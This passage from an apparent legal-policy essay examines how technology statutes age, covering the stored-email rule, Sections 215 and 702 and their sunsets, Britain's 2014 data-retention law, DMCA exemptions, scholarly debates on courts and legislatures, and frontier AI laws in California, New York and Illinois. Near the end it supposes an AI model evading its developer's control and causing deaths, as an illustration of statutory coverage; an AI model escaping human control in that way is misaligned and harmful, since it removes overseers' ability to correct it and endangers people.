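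The best-known outdated part is the 180-day rule for stored email. Police needed a warrant to obtain a message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For an older message they needed only a subpoena or a court order with a weaker standard of proof. In 1986 people usually downloaded their mail to their own computers and storage was expensive, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. By the mid-2000s providers were offering enough free storage to keep everything, and people left years of private letters on servers. The rule was highly specific and suited to the email of 1986, but it kept applying as technology changed and gave police access to more and more mail without a warrant.

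A court, rather than Congress, corrected most of the Stored Communications Act's outdated treatment of email. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails from a businessman's internet provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of email, whatever its age, and that the act was unconstitutional where it let police obtain them without a warrant. The ruling was binding only in the four states of that court's circuit, but Google, Microsoft and other large providers then began demanding warrants for content across the country. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled basis for treating older email differently.

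Congress still didn't change the text. In April 2016, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for all stored email. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot obtain warrants, objected, and the bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it after colleagues tried to add new powers for the FBI. The House passed it again in 2017, and again the Senate didn't vote. Brookings notes that members have introduced bills to update the existing act in every Congress for 15 years.

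Congress acted faster when a gap in the law hindered the police. In July 2016 an appeals court ruled that a warrant under the act did not cover emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Twenty months later, in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress attached the CLOUD Act to a spending bill, requiring American providers to hand over data wherever they stored it. As Ohm predicted, officials who lose access to data do return to Congress to ask for it. Congress passed no statute for email users, even though large technology companies lobbied for them and the House supported them unanimously.

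Brookings suggests that Congress needs better technical advice, since in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had helped with the 1986 act. Better advice might help with newer problems, but a lack of advice can't explain why Congress failed to update the old email rule, which hardly anyone defended by 2016.

Courts are also a slow substitute. According to Brookings, the Supreme Court took more than nine years from the search to rule on thermal imaging of a house, more than six for a GPS tracker on a car, almost five for a phone taken from an arrested man, and more than seven for the location records in *Carpenter*. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police sought data from Google in 2019 on phones near a crime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal* (2026) reports that the Court ruled in June 2026 that the government needs a warrant to obtain such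 location history. By then Google had changed its service and could no longer answer such requests as before.

### Section 215, renewed in the dark

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain an order for "any tangible things" it wanted for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government, issued these orders. The wording was technology-neutral, but Congress set the section, unlike the act's new definition of a pen register, to expire at the end of 2005.

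Congress missed that date, passed two short extensions, and renewed the section in March 2006 until the end of 2009, with serious revisions. One of them required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things it wanted were "relevant" to an investigation. Congress intended this as a limit, but two months later the court secretly accepted the government's argument that the records of nearly all American telephone calls were relevant, because analysts might need to search them for links to terrorists. On that legal basis, the National Security Agency collected the records in bulk every day.

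Between December 2009 and May 2011, Congress extended the section four more times without changing it, the last time for four years. Members could read a classified description of the programme, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not circulate the letter that would have told the rest of the House about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, could say in public only that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law.

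Most members of Congress and the public learned of the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave documents to journalists. The government defended the programme partly by arguing that Congress had approved its reading of section 215 of the Patriot Act by re-enacting the section. A judge on the surveillance court accepted this argument, but a federal appeals court in New York rejected it in May 2015. The appeals court held that the section had never authorized bulk collection, and that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that most members and the public didn't know about. An uninformed renewal can therefore do more harm than wasting time, because it lets officials argue that the legislature has agreed with them.

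The section lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the USA FREEDOM Act became law the next day. The Act ended bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies, and required the government to ask for records connected to a particular person, account or device. It also required the government to publish or summarise the court's important rulings. Congress had seriously reconsidered the law, which it had not done at the 2010 and 2011 deadlines under the same wording, so the leak and the appeals court's ruling probably mattered more than the date. But the date did keep Congress from putting the subject off the way it had put off email.

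Congress moved the new end date from December 2019 to March 15, 2020. That spring the House and Senate each passed a renewal of section 215, but in different versions. President Trump threatened a veto, and the bill died. The section expired except for investigations that had already begun, and an older, narrower provision came back into effect, covering the records of businesses such as hotels and car-rental companies.

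### Section 702 and its six deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad by requiring American communications companies to help. The original 1978 act required the government to show the surveillance court probable cause for each target. Under section 702, the court instead approves a certification for up to a year at a time, along with procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. The agencies then choose the targets, an estimated 349,823 in 2025. If a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

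Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) grew out of a temporary law, the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 for 180 days. That law expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with a fuller scheme that gave the FISA court more to review. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal since has set a new end date, and that Congress has generally used the renewals to amend the section.

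| Enacted | New end date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | December 31, 2012 | Congress created section 702 |
| December 2012 | December 31, 2017 | Nothing of substance |
| January 2018 | December 31, 2023 | Rules for searching the data, and a warrant requirement for a small class of FBI searches |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | Many new safeguards, and wider powers |
| April 2026, in two steps | April 30, then June 12, 2026 | Nothing |

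Congress also passed stopgaps in December 2017 and December 2023, while it was still negotiating. In 2012, six months before Snowden's documents made the programme famous, the Senate voted down every amendment, including one calling for an estimate of how many Americans' communications the agencies had collected.

The 2024 renewal went much further. Congress banned the collection of messages that only mention a target, required yearly training for FBI staff who search the data, and tightened approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. It also let the agencies collect information on drug trafficking, and extended the duty to help to many companies that merely have access to communications equipment. In a fact sheet, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than 50 reforms that protect civil liberties. Goitein (2026),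 who criticises the programme, told Congress that the same act had vastly expanded its potential reach. Both descriptions are fair. The renewal was not routine even where the law stayed the same. The House voted on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, and the proposal failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

It is hard to tell how much the safeguards achieved. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But the number had already roughly halved by 2023, before Congress acted, and Goitein says the FBI failed to record some of its searches.

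### What happened to section 702 in 2026

The next deadline was April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one (Michigan Public, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026), so Congress extended the section to April 30 instead. In the last week of April, the House passed a three-year renewal with some changes. To get the votes, its leaders had attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had already said would not pass there. In what CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls a "perennial ritual," both chambers agreed hours before the deadline to extend the section for another six weeks.

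Wyden used that deadline to ask for information. On March 17 the surveillance court had issued a classified opinion that, he said, found major compliance problems. The Senate needed his consent to pass the extension quickly. He gave it after the leaders of the Intelligence Committee agreed to send a letter asking the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days, "to inform the Senate debate", as the Congressional Record (2026) shows. The end date gave him leverage to demand the facts that legislators had lacked in 2011, but the administration had still not published the opinion by early December.

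On June 11 the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Most Democrats refused to renew the power while Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to the president, was acting director of national intelligence. Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement first, which was the only dispute about how the section should work. A few days later President Trump said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated bill on elections, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

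On June 12 the end date took effect and automatically repealed section 702, along with the rest of Title VII, the part of the act that contains it. But collection didn't stop. Congress had included a transition clause in 2008, under which existing orders last until their own expiry dates. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out the consequences:

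- The agencies may continue to collect and search communications under the certification that the court reportedly approved in March, for up to a year from its approval. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, puts the last day at March 17, 2027.
- Companies must still obey directives that they received before the repeal. The court can hold them in contempt if they refuse, and the section's protection against liability still covers them if they comply.
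- Once the certification expires, the government will generally have to go back to individual court orders under the 1978 act.

The clause has some precedent. After the temporary law of 2007 expired, the surveillance court held that it could still enforce a directive the government had issued earlier. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a company could try to challenge the clause again, but that advocates on all sides think this would probably fail. It is less clear whether the agencies can add new targets. The Foundation for American Innovation says they cannot, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no such limit. Since the court approves procedures and leaves the choice of targets to the agencies, the surviving certification seems to cover new targets too.

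Congress lost interest while collection continued. In July Roll Call found members busy with other bills, and one member described the program as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the section. Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before newly elected members arrived in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Himes as wanting to hurry because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected to a renewal without proper debate. As of November 18 negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the section, and in early December 2026 it was still repealed.

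The transition clause made the deadline much less forceful, because the repeal's main effect comes nine months after the repeal itself. Congressional leaders had warned that surveillance would "go dark", and the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* argues that they used the warning to press members into accepting bills they could not amend. A delay can help Congress reconsider the law by removing that pressure, though it also removes the reason to finish.

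The surveillance may continue even after the law expires. In June the chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. If the president relied on such an order, the lapse would have moved the decision from Congress to the executive, the opposite of what Ohm wants from laws that expire.

### Britain's emergency law of 2014

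Parliament met the one deadline in Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act. In April 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. British rules depended on the directive, so in July Parliament passed the act as a replacement, within a week of the government announcing it. The act let ministers order companies to keep, for up to 12 months, data on who had contacted whom, when and from where. In return for the hurried vote, the act would expire on December 31, 2016, and David Anderson, a lawyer independent of the government, would review the whole field before then.

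Anderson published his report in June 2015, a year and a half before the end date. The government produced a draft bill that November, several parliamentary committees examined it, and the Investigatory Powers Act became law in November 2016. Parliament had reconsidered the subject properly, and the Act increased both the state's powers and the supervision of them. Judges now had to approve interception warrants that ministers had previously issued alone, and the government could require companies to keep records of which internet services each customer had used.

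However, Parliament kept the most doubtful part. Ten days before the old act expired, the EU court ruled that governments may not require companies to retain everyone's data indiscriminately. The new act continued much the same scheme, and the government had to narrow it after losing in the High Court in 2018. So the courts still had to correct the law despite a careful review.

The 2016 act has no end date and instead required the Home Secretary to report after about five years on how it was working. That report came out in 2023, and Parliament amended the act in 2024, partly to loosen the rules on some large sets of personal data. The duty to review was enough to bring Parliament back to the law, but the government wanted the changes, and a British government with a majority can usually find time for a bill it wants. American sponsors have to get the same text through both chambers of Congress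 and past the president, and the renewal of section 215 failed in that process.

### Digital locks, reviewed every three years

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Congress worried that the ban would also block lawful uses, so it told the Library of Congress to consider exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Each exemption lasts until the next round. The ninth round ended in October 2024.

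The exemptions have changed as people found out what the ban prevented. The first round, in 2000, allowed only two, one of them for people studying which websites filtering software blocked. In 2006, film and media professors gained permission to copy clips from DVDs for their classes. The 2010 round extended this permission to other university teachers, documentary makers and people making non-commercial videos. In 2015, the Library added exemptions for repairing cars and tractors and for researching security flaws. Few legislatures revisit a law this often or in this much detail.

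The procedure also took away a permission people were using. From 2006 the Library let owners unlock their mobile phones to switch networks, but in 2012 it declined to continue this for newly bought phones. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress passed a short act that restored the exemption. Congress acted within two years because many people noticed the loss on a particular date and knew whom to blame, whereas the 180-day rule began to expose people's old email without any similar notice.

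Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the burden on applicants. For years, anyone who wanted to keep an exemption had to prove the need for it from scratch, often against well-paid lawyers for film studios and software companies. The Copyright Office made unopposed renewals much easier in 2018. A more basic complaint is that the Library can exempt breaking a lock but cannot waive the separate ban on selling the tools to do it. A farmer may therefore be allowed to bypass the lock on a tractor's software but have no lawful way to buy a program that does so.

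Congress would have to change the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumvention tools, and it has left that ban in place since 1998. The Copyright Office's regular exemption reviews may make it easier for Congress not to act, because members can send people with complaints there. The Office reconsiders how the law applies, but only within limits that Congress set when DVDs were new.

### What the records support

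These cases can't show how often legislatures return to old laws. Scholars and journalists write about section 702 because people fight over it, and Congress puts end dates on surveillance powers because they are contentious. An uncontroversial law on fax advertising, for example, might lapse unnoticed or be renewed without debate. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of all technology laws from some period, with and without end dates, and a record of what happened to each.

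The broader evidence on sunsets is mostly about American state agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Around a third of them later repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews cost too much for what they achieved. Texas kept its system, in which permanent staff publish a report on each agency before the legislature votes. In several hundred reviews since 1977, legislators there have abolished about 40 agencies and merged or changed many more. This record lends some support to Gersen's view that a second vote can use new information, and to requiring a published review. But deciding whether a state needs a licensing board is easier than deciding how police should search email, so the Texas figures are limited evidence about technology laws.

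In the selected cases, Congress did sometimes return to its laws, rewriting section 215 in 2015 and section 702 in 2024. But a drafter can't assume that legislators will amend an outdated rule, since even a unanimous House vote failed to remove the 180-day rule. End dates reliably produced votes, but many of those votes only postponed the expiry. The fuller revisions came when legislators also had new information, such as Snowden's documents in 2015 or Anderson's report in Britain.

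The records support end dates more than specific wording as a way to make legislatures revisit laws. Sections 215 and 702 were both broad, but Congress had to keep voting on them because they were set to expire, whatever technology people were using. A legislature that wants a law reconsidered can therefore write it in neutral terms and give it an end date. Specific wording alone brought Congress back mainly when it obstructed the government, as it did with pen registers and with Microsoft's server in Ireland. That is useful to someone who wants to limit official powers. But when a law protects the public from companies, the people harmed by a gap are more like the email users, and a drafter who relies on them to get it closed may wait decades.

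## Whether legislatures decide better than courts and agencies

A legislature can make an old law worse by revising it. When Congress rewrote the pen register statute in 2001, it extended a weak standard from telephone numbers to the internet. So the case for specific drafting also depends on legislatures making better detailed choices than the courts and agencies that would otherwise apply a general law.

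### Kerr and Solove on police technology

The Fourth Amendment is about as technology-neutral as a law can be. Courts extend this old, general rule when they apply it to new devices, while Congress usually responds to such devices with new, more specific rules.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to use this or other technology "not in general public use" that reveals details of a home. Justice Scalia thought the Court had to "take the long view" and plan for devices that did not exist yet. Kerr (2004), in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, criticised this approach. He wanted courts to be cautious while a technology is changing and to let legislatures write the main rules, because he thought legislatures were better informed, quicker,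 and better able to balance privacy against police needs.

His most detailed argument is about information. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, he points out that judges work from a brief factual record, narrow legal arguments and a short hearing. That is enough for a traffic stop, which any judge understands, but with encryption or data mining, judges often rely on metaphors and cannot tell whether the facts before them are typical.

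Kerr gives the example of *United States v. Bach* in *Technology, privacy, and the courts*. A trial judge held that a police officer must be physically present whenever an internet provider searches its servers in response to a warrant. The judge meant to protect privacy, but the rule would have slowed investigations or kept officers permanently at providers' offices, with no benefit to customers. An appeals court reversed the decision.

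Solove (2005), in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, calls *Bach* a success. Kerr had explained the technology to the appeals court in a brief, and the court got the answer right. Solove sees no reason to think the average legislator understands technology better than the average judge, who can hear experts and focus on one case. But the correction in *Bach* needed an appeal and a volunteer expert, and a judge has neither when only the government appears, as with most pen register orders.

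Kerr argued that Fourth Amendment rules lag at least a decade behind statutes and technology. Police used pen registers widely by the 1960s, but the Supreme Court did not rule on them until 1979. Solove answers that Congress did not regulate them until 1986. He counts only five major changes to federal surveillance law between 1934 and 2001, with gaps of 34, 18 and 15 years between the main domestic statutes. The 1934 law also failed, because it banned "intercepting and divulging" a message, and the Justice Department read this as letting the FBI tap telephones as long as it did not disclose the results in court. Solove adds that courts have to rule when somebody brings a case, but Congress can ignore a problem. The later history of stored email supports him, because an appeals court required a warrant in 2010 and Congress still has not.

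Kerr also expected statutes to be clearer and better balanced. Solove lists technologies that they did not cover in 2005, including satellite tracking, facial recognition and silent video. Many of the surveillance statutes let police obtain data by showing only that it was relevant, and did not exclude illegally gathered evidence, so defendants had little reason to challenge violations. On clarity, Solove quotes Kerr's own description of electronic surveillance law as "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable." Judges still have to interpret these statutes, so they need to understand the technology even when the law is detailed. A detailed law may even add to their work by making them fit a new device into definitions written for an old one.

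According to Solove, Kerr (2005) objected in *Congress, the Courts, and New Technologies* that Solove was comparing real statutes with an ideal Fourth Amendment. The criticism is fair, because the Supreme Court gave dialled numbers no protection in *Smith v. Maryland*, and even the weak statute of 1986 improved on that. Solove replies that he is asking which branch should take the lead in future. He does not claim that courts are naturally better at it, and he thinks neither branch has a strong advantage.

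The case for judicial caution is weaker for technology-neutral statutes than for the Constitution, provided that Congress does correct courts' mistakes. Congress cannot overrule a court that reads the Fourth Amendment too broadly, but it can amend a neutral statute that a court has read too broadly or too narrowly.

Solove's model is the Wiretap Act. In 1967 the Supreme Court set out what a wiretapping law would have to contain, and a year later Congress supplied the details. The Act allowed 30 days of listening, much longer than an ordinary search, but required police to show that other methods would not work and to limit what they recorded. Solove would let Congress depart from the usual warrant rules in this way, while courts check that searches stay limited, target particular suspects and have outside supervision. Kerr later wanted less interaction between the branches. According to Kahn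 Fogel (2018), Kerr thinks courts should treat legislation as irrelevant when they decide what the Fourth Amendment requires, so that each branch keeps its advantages.

### Reading unclear powers narrowly

Under the "rule of lenity", criminal courts read an ambiguous offence in the defendant's favour. In *A Rule of Lenity for National Security Surveillance Law* (2014), Kerr proposed that Congress adopt a similar rule for intelligence powers. If a statute were unclear about whether the government had a power, courts would hold that it did not, and the government could ask Congress for it.

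Under Kerr's rule, the surveillance court could have read "relevant" in section 215 to cover nearly every American's telephone records only if it thought the word clearly had that meaning. Otherwise, the National Security Agency would have had to ask Congress to authorize bulk collection. Ohm wants technology-specific surveillance laws to force officials back to Congress, but Kerr's rule would do this without naming any technology.

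The rule of lenity works only if judges admit that a text is ambiguous, and a judge who hears only the government may find the text clear. Kerr (2013), in *More on the Rule of Lenity*, accepts that the rule would not be enough by itself.

Courts would also have to apply it carefully to laws that both grant and restrict powers. Before 2001, the Justice Department's narrow reading of the pen register definition left police free to use cell-site simulators without an order. To protect people in that situation, a court would have to choose the reading that restrains the police more, which may not be the narrower one.

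The rule would also work poorly for laws that regulate companies. If courts read every unclear duty narrowly, companies would benefit from the ambiguity, and their customers would have to ask Congress for a clearer law.

### Ohm on who fills in the details

In *Focusing Privacy Law*, Ohm argues that Congress should make more of the detailed choices about regulating companies too. He wants narrow laws that cover sensitive types of data or risky uses of data, not particular devices. A law on precise location data, for example, could be narrow and still technology-neutral, because it would apply to phones, cars and anything else that records where people go.

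He objects that broad privacy laws move decisions from Congress to agencies and then to the companies themselves. A law that covers all "personal data" leaves an agency to decide which practices are acceptable. The agency often lets companies interpret the rules first, an approach known as collaborative governance. But the agency sees little of what companies do with data, so a company's first interpretation is usually the only one. If a law requires a delivery company to keep data only as long as "reasonably necessary", its managers may decide that they need two years of customers' movements for planning. If the law instead set a 30-day limit on location records, they would have much less to decide.

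Ohm supports this with research on corporate privacy staff. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed senior privacy officers, who thought open-ended laws gave them influence. Ari Waldman later interviewed more junior staff as well, and found that employees often lost arguments with managers who wanted revenue. Ohm concludes that privacy staff need to be able to point to a rule with specific requirements and penalties. The interviews are useful evidence of how such arguments go, but they do not measure how much data the companies collected under each kind of law.

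Ohm concedes that, on competence alone, most people would prefer expert agencies to legislators for something as complex as the information economy. But the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division had only 40 to 45 employees in 2023. He thinks such an agency would do better enforcing a few clear rules than working out a broad one. He adds that Congress is more accountable to voters and already writes detailed laws on subjects such as tax and nuclear energy. Congress revises the tax code almost every year, though, and has given privacy statutes much less attention.

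Courts can still make large policy choices under a narrow law. The Illinois biometric privacy act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people could sue without proving actual harm, and in 2023 it held that every scan was a separate violation. At $1,000 for each negligent violation, an employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 working days could in theory claim $500,000. The legislature corrected this quickly, amending the act in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count once, but employers wanted the change.

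Solove raises another objection to laws about sensitive data, arguing that software can now infer sensitive facts from ordinary information. For example, a shop may be able to guess an illness from somebody's purchases. Ohm answers that a law can cover data "revealing" a sensitive fact, and that a regulator could publish lists of the inferences companies can draw. This answer is workable, but it returns some of the detailed choices to an agency.

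### What Loper Bright changes

Recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened federal agencies also support Ohm's argument. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear term means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

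The decision treats express grants of discretion differently. If a statute directs an agency to define a term or to require "appropriate" measures, judges decide how far that power extends and whether the agency reasoned properly. Within those limits, the agency chooses the definition or the measures.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has stricter rules for a "telecommunications service" than for an "information service". The Federal Communications Commission changed its classification of broadband internet access several times, and under *Chevron* the courts upheld both classifications. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that broadband is an information service. It struck down the commission's net neutrality rules, which required providers to treat internet traffic equally. The commission can no longer change broadband's classification by reinterpreting the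 statute.

This makes old neutral laws less adaptable. An agency could revise its interpretation as a technology changed, but a court's interpretation normally stands until a higher court or Congress changes it. Companies gain some stability in return, though *Corner Post*, another 2024 decision that Ohm cites, reduces it because a new company may now be able to challenge a decades-old agency rule.

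Ohm wants Congress to respond with clearer and narrower statutes. Congress could also write more express grants of discretion. Neither response requires it to name a technology. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 does both. It protects only children's data and lists what counts as "personal information", but it also lets the Federal Trade Commission add other identifiers that allow someone to contact a specific person. In 2013 the commission added photographs, location data and the identifiers that track people across websites, so Congress did not have to vote again when children started using smartphones. But an express grant does not give an agency more staff, so it only partly answers Ohm's worry about underfunded regulators.

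### Lobbying on narrow and broad bills

Ohm also uses public choice theory, which treats lawmaking as the product of interests, lobbying and officials' incentives. A broad privacy bill affects nearly every company, so nearly every company lobbies on it. The largest platforms may see it as a threat to their existence and spend heavily on lobbying. Civil society groups have to form coalitions to compete. Large organisations, some with corporate funding, tend to lead these coalitions, and members drop proposals that the others will not support.

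A narrow bill should draw fewer companies into the debate and more people who know the subject. Children's organisations take part in debates about children's data, and civil rights groups have joined debates about algorithms in policing and housing. Ohm expects the resulting laws to be stronger and easier to amend, because fewer parties had to agree to the original terms.

Dickinson draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same theory. He relies on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a small group with a lot at stake will organise better than a large public whose members each have little to gain or lose. On this view, big technology companies will shape detailed rules to suit themselves. His recent example is Mississippi's law requiring social media services to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the main platforms, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked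 the means to comply.

The example shows that a rule can burden small companies more than large ones. A trade group representing the large platforms sued to block the law, so the example is weaker evidence of capture, though a rule may still help large companies that opposed it.

Dickinson does not compare narrow bills with broad ones, and he would be suspicious of both. But his argument suggests different results from Ohm's if legislators replace a broad bill with a narrow one:

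| What to measure | Ohm | Dickinson's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate lobbying | Falls, except among companies that depend on the regulated data or use | Large companies with a stake still lobby |
| Other participants | More specialist and local groups | The public remains too dispersed to compete |
| Final text | Stronger protection | Terms that suit established companies |
| Later amendments | Easier | Established companies defend rules that favour them |

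Ohm's evidence covers mainly broad bills. He cites press reports that data brokers lobbied more when Congress considered a general privacy bill in 2022. A designer of the Obama administration's privacy bill wrote that officials weakened it to win business support, but did not win that support and lost civil society groups as well. These accounts show that broad bills attract lobbyists and can be weakened, but not that narrower bills on the same subject would have done better.

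The narrow laws offer mixed support for Ohm's prediction. The Illinois biometric act fits, since it passed with strong remedies and later led large companies to change their products. But companies may have ignored the bill because face recognition was not yet an important business when it passed in 2008. Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination covered a particular use of data, but that use mattered to employers, lenders and insurers as well as software companies. After heavy lobbying, the legislature postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect. Ohm anticipates such cases, saying that a law aimed at a company's main source of revenue, such as digital advertising, might still face fierce opposition.

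His claim about amendments is harder to accept. He argues that many online privacy laws are old because they rest on broad compromises, and cites the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. But that act is fairly narrow, and elsewhere in the article he lists it among the federal laws on sensitive information. Being narrow did not make its rule on old email easier to amend.

A better test would compare narrow and broad bills on the same subject, introduced in the same legislature at about the same time. Researchers could count how many companies and other groups lobbied on each bill, then compare the first draft with the final text. American disclosure reports would help with the count, but they generally give a client's total spending for a quarter, not its spending on each bill. The amount of lobbying also would not settle the matter, because two hundred companies with different aims may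 influence a broad bill less than five companies that agree influence a narrow one.

### What a lawmaker needs to know

Dickinson also objects that legislators and regulators lack the knowledge to write detailed technology rules. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is local, changes quickly and never reaches a central authority. In Dickinson's view, lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and they write rules before anyone knows which questions the law needs to answer. He would leave most of those questions to courts, which decide after something has happened.

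Kerr thinks it is courts that are badly informed, but the two have different kinds of knowledge in mind. A judge in a lawsuit over a crash can learn in detail what one car did and who could have prevented it. The judge may not learn how common such crashes are or how other manufacturers avoid them, but a legislature can ask about both. Kerr also doesn't prefer legislatures for everything. Dickinson cites a 2016 article in which Kerr wants courts to use social norms to decide what counts as trespass on a computer.

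Dickinson's objection is also stronger against some detailed rules than others. Bennett Moses noted that statutes on IVF went wrong because their drafters had a particular procedure in mind. A law limiting how long companies may keep location records needs much less technical foresight. Legislators have to know that such records can expose people to stalking or discrimination, and decide how much inconvenience to business is acceptable. That decision is a choice between competing interests, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. If the law also named the encryption method that companies must use, legislators would have to predict which methods will still be secure in ten years. They could instead require secure storage and expressly authorise an agency to set and update the technical standard.

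## How frontier AI statutes combine specific triggers and open duties

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law has a mostly specific trigger, using numbers to define which developers it covers, and mostly open duties, which leave those developers to work out much of what they must do.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. The template comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. New York first passed a RAISE Act with different definitions, then replaced the text before the act took effect, through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois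 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

### The triggers

All three laws define a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' earnings, is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

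| Clause | Specific or neutral | Fixed or open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Specific | Fixed, apart from doubts about what to count |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Neutral | Fixed |
| Publish a safety framework | Neutral, but only for frontier models | Topics fixed, content open |
| Report critical safety incidents | Neutral, but only for frontier models | Deadline fixed, some terms open |
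| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois only) | Neutral, but about the duties above | Interval fixed, standard partly open |

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is close to what Casey and Lemley mean by regulating verbs. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

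None of this depends on how the model works, but the definition covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with compute above the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, escaped its developer's control and people died. If the developer had also trained a model above the threshold, California would encourage but not require it to report the incident. Otherwise, the law would not apply to the developer at all.

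California made one exception to its use of "frontier model" in its whistleblower chapter, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a danger from a smaller model. Illinois used "frontier model" throughout, so its whistleblower protection is narrower.

### The duties

A frontier developer below the revenue line has light duties. It must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three laws, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignores these duties faces no fine under that clause.

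A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. In California and Illinois, the developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may produce fuller documents. No state sets a maximum level of risk. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if the developer breaks its framework. The developer can also weaken the framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

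The developer helps interpret the law. It must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and it must also publish a framework describing how it decides whether a modification counts as substantial. Ohm complained that a company's first interpretation of a broad privacy law is usually the only one, but here outsiders can at least read the company's interpretation.

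From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor may see unredacted documents and will report on the developer's internal controls and whether it has complied with the law. A developer could pass the audit with a weak framework if it follows that framework carefully.

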